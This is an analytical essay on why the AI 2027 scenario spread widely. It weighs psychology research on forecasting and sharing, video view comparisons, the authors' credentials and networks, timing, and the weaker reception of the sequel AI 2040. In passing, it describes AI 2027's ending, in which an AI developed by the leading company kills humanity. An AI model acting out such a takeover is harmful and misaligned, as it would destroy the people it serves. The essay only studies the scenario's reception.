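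Tversky and Kahneman found this mistake among experts as well as lay people. It appeared when the same people judged both statements and when separate groups judged the single event and the combination. Some of the problems were about political forecasting, which is closer to AI 2027 than the Linda problem is.

The comparison between groups can be read more charitably. In one problem, some people judged how likely a suspension of diplomatic relations was, while others judged how likely it was that Poland would be invaded and relations suspended. People who saw only the suspension may not have thought of a cause for it. Those who also read about the invasion had a new reason to expect a suspension, and could reasonably give a higher number. Readers of AI 2027 who had never considered that AI might do AI research may similarly learn of a possible route to superintelligence, and can reasonably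 take superintelligence more seriously as a result. They would commit a fallacy only if they thought the whole plot, with its stolen model and its 6–4 vote, more likely than superintelligence by any route.

The wording of the question matters too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people answer in frequencies, for example by saying how many out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Collins, who reviewed the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathized with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his attempt to discredit the original findings. Gigerenzer's remedy is hard to apply to AI 2027, because there are no past intelligence explosions from which to count how many led to a robot economy.

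These experiments are about belief, but people can share a story they don't believe. Marcus doubted most of AI 2027 and still suggested that Netflix buy it. The research helps explain why a reader might find the scenario convincing but is much weaker evidence about why the scenario spread.

### Which articles people share

Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman studied more directly why articles spread. They recorded which of the nearly 7,000 articles The New York Times published online over three months reached its "most emailed" list. They measured how positive each article was and how much it evoked emotions such as awe, anger, anxiety and sadness. Articles at the top of the home page get more readers whatever their tone, so Berger and Milkman controlled for where each article had appeared, as they explained in *The Secret to Online Success* in Scientific American. They also ran laboratory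 experiments to check that emotion itself made people more willing to share.

According to *Emotion and Virality* (2014), people were more likely to share articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety, all high-arousal emotions, and less likely to share sad ones. Overall, positive articles were shared more than negative ones.

Anxiety and awe could both have helped AI 2027 spread. But some readers responded with despair, which on Berger and Milkman's account should make people less likely to share a story. They also found that positive articles were shared more than negative ones, which weakens the explanation that AI 2027 spread simply because it was bleak.

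Other parts of the study don't apply to a long online document. Every article in it came from a newspaper that already had a huge readership, whereas AI 2027 began on a new website. A Times article takes a few minutes to read, so the person sharing it has probably finished it. AI 2027 takes far longer, and people could easily share it after reading the first chapter. The "most emailed" list shows only that an article passed a threshold, so it can't be used to explain why one piece gets a million readers and another gets twenty million.

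Emailing links is also a small part of how videos spread. Only 4% of traffic to the 80,000 Hours film on AI 2027 came from outside YouTube. The figure for the Grok film was 1.1%, and 80,000 Hours took the difference as evidence that people shared the AI 2027 film more. Most viewers still probably found it through YouTube, whose recommendations depend on what people click and watch as well as what they send to friends.

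### What happened when other people told the story

The best evidence that the story itself explains the spread comes from comparing videos about it with others by the same makers. By December 2025, 80,000 Hours' film about AI 2027 had 8.9 million views and its film about Grok had 2.7 million. The two had the same presenter and similar budgets. The AI 2027 film had been online three months longer, but it also got more views than the Grok film on most days after both were out. Mithuna Yoganathan's video about the scenario and the BBC's film also did unusually well for their channels.

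80,000 Hours concluded that AI 2027 "seems to do well by default" as a topic. It also credited storytelling, which makes people want to keep watching. Storytelling doesn't explain the gap between its own films, because both were built around stories. The Grok film even held viewers slightly better, with the average viewing covering 35% of it, compared with 29% of the AI 2027 film. People were more willing to start the AI 2027 film, or YouTube showed it to more people, possibly because of the subject, the title or the scenario's existing fame.

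AI 2027 was already famous when all three makers chose it, which is a problem for the comparison. About a million people had visited the website by then, so the makers knew the subject was popular.

Two frightening pieces by other writers went viral in 2026. One was a scenario set in 2028, in which AI causes mass unemployment and ruins the food delivery company DoorDash. Muse by Clios' *A Blog Post From the 'Near Future' Offers Lessons for Today's Storytellers* credited its success to specific details and to looking back from an imagined future, which made a hypothetical crisis "feel inevitable". The other was an essay by a writer called Shumer. In the passage quoted in Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?*, Shumer addresses readers directly rather than telling a story, and warns that AI capable of massive disruption could exist by the end of the year, though the effects would take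 longer to spread through the economy.

Both pieces show that frightening writing about AI can spread without Kokotajlo's record. But commentators draw lessons from successful pieces and rarely examine the detailed scenarios that few people read. Lifland told AXRP that the alternative scenarios people submitted after AI 2027 were less exciting than the team had hoped. Those scenarios were also concrete, but none became famous.

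### Credentials and timing

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast and his refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement gave interviewers a reason to trust him and probably made it easier to get a column in The New York Times. But the forecast had been public for more than three years and his resignation for almost one, and neither had brought him an audience of this size.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 suggests that seniority matters less than one might expect. Coxon's post warning that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" got more than 100 million views. More senior and better-credentialed people had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), which attributed the post's reach to a change in the public and political mood. But Coxon had worked at Anthropic, so the case doesn't show that an unknown outsider would have done as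 well.

Expectations about AI were also changing when AI 2027 came out. The AI Futures Project began its foreword by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. One of the reports it linked to, published on 21 January 2025, ten weeks before the launch, covered the Anthropic chief's view that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. Readers who had seen such predictions in the business news might wonder what they would mean in practice.

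But other writers on AI had the same opportunity. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays from 2024, had also forecast AGI by 2027. AI 2027 also came out in a bad week, the same one as President Trump's tariffs. Good timing may have been necessary for its success, but it can't explain why AI 2027 did better than other documents published in the same period.

Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had already written a concrete, dated scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, but there is no sign that it reached a mass audience in 2021. Chatbots were not yet popular, Kokotajlo was less well known, Alexander had not rewritten it, and the story stopped before superintelligence. Any of these differences could explain why *AI 2027* spread further.

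### The sequel, AI 2040

The same group released *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Inspectors monitor each country's data centers, companies publish their AI research, and developers pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gave this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

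Many of the people who had promoted AI 2027 also promoted the new scenario. Alexander introduced it on his blog, Kokotajlo returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast, and Kevin Frazier interviewed him for Lawfare, as he had in 2025. Axios reported the story first, and Semafor published a column the next day. Mowshowitz collected reactions at length in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Several specialists criticized the scenario, and the group replied to one of them in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*.

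No visitor count for the AI 2040 website has been found. The announcement on the group's blog had about 200 likes in November, but that is a poor measure of how many people read the scenario. The coverage found so far includes only two general news outlets, Axios and Semafor. By contrast, five months after its release, AI 2027 had been the subject of a long New York Times interview, a BBC film, and a YouTube film with more than 3 million views.

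Networks and credentials alone don't explain why AI 2027 spread, because AI 2040 had both and did not do as well. The group was better known by then and had gained Ryan Greenblatt, who came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 contest for AI forecasters. The timing should also have helped AI 2040. That same month, the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* described an open letter in which more than 200 experts, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned of an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution.

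The sequel's apparently smaller reach therefore gives some support to the frightening story. But the two scenarios differ in many other ways:

| | AI 2027 | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A prediction | A recommendation |
| Year in the title | Two years away | Fourteen years away |
| Main ending | AI kills humanity | Humans stay in control until they trust AI enough to hand over |
| Alexander's part | Rewrote it and signed it | Wrote less and is not an author |
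| Novelty | The group's first scenario | A sequel |
| Competing news | Trump's tariffs | OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on the same day |
| Time to find an audience by December 2026 | 20 months | 5 months |

Alexander said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that not being listed as an author gave him more freedom to discuss the plan. He also said the release date had moved later and then earlier, so the group may have had less control over the launch than in 2025.

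The new scenario was also harder to sum up in one alarming sentence. Mowshowitz expected most people to hear only a few points about it, beginning with the advice to slow down AI and make a deal with China. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had commented on drafts, recommended removing the dates so that people wouldn't fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagreed because he thought critics would mock the authors for refusing to give any.

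Semafor's columnist thought AI 2027 had used fear as a motivator and wondered whether optimism might persuade better. Berger and Milkman's finding about positive articles gives this idea some support. The early reception of AI 2040 does not support it, though the columnist also warned that the plan was "not light reading" and a bit like a fairy tale. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped that "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling.

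### The authors' account and a critic's

Lifland mostly credited the scenario format. He told AXRP that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish it. He also gave a good deal of credit to Alexander's rewriting. Even so, the response was far better than the team had expected, at around the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible.

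Before the launch, the team knew about the story, the authors' track records and contacts, and the company leaders' forecasts. If these had made success predictable, the team should have expected a larger audience than it did. The makers of the 80,000 Hours film were even further off, forecasting 50,000 views at most. Luck probably played a large part, and any explanation looks more convincing now than it would have in March 2025.

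Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, came to a similar view of the writing from a more critical position. In the post, published the day after the group's November forecast, Wennerberg quoted the passage about biological weapons from AI 2027 and complained that the new report buried the threat of extinction under "dry qualifiers". Largely the same group produced both documents, but the forecast got much less coverage. This fits the explanation based on the story, although a forecast update was unlikely to get as much coverage as a thriller anyway.

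Wennerberg also thought that very few people outside the authors' own community took the warnings seriously. The main evidence was that an audience had laughed at a question about them during a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx. This is weak evidence, and people at such a talk are probably more skeptical than most. Still, millions of views don't show that millions of people were convinced. Marx explained apocalyptic stories differently, saying that they make AI companies' products sound powerful and distract from more ordinary harms. Wennerberg did not accept that AI safety researchers were acting for the industry. AI 2027 would also be an odd way to promote AI companies, since it describes the leading company's product killing the people who use it.

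### How the explanations rank

Networks are the best-supported explanation for how AI 2027 spread in its first few weeks, because the people who promoted it immediately are known by name and many had seen it before publication. The story is the second-best-supported explanation, and it probably did more than the networks to bring the scenario to the general public. Retellings did well on several unrelated channels, while the same network seems to have achieved less with a hopeful sequel.

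Timing ranks third. It fits the growing interest in AI warnings but doesn't explain why people chose this one. Credentials rank fourth, since they gave the authors access but had not drawn a mass audience before. Vance's endorsement ranks last, because it came after the first million visitors and no later jump in visitors can be traced to it.

Some of these explanations can't be separated on present evidence. Kokotajlo's record brought him many of his contacts, and Alexander vouched for that record to his own large readership, so credentials and networks reinforced each other. The frightening story also came with a date only two years away, at a time when company leaders were giving similar dates. Nobody knows how widely the same story would have spread if it had been set in 2035, or published in a year when AI was out of the news.

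The AI Futures Project could settle part of this by publishing the website's daily visit counts and the links people followed to reach it. Researchers could test the rest by giving randomly chosen readers the scenario with or without the authors' biographies, the extinction ending and the year in the title, then asking whether they would send it to a friend.
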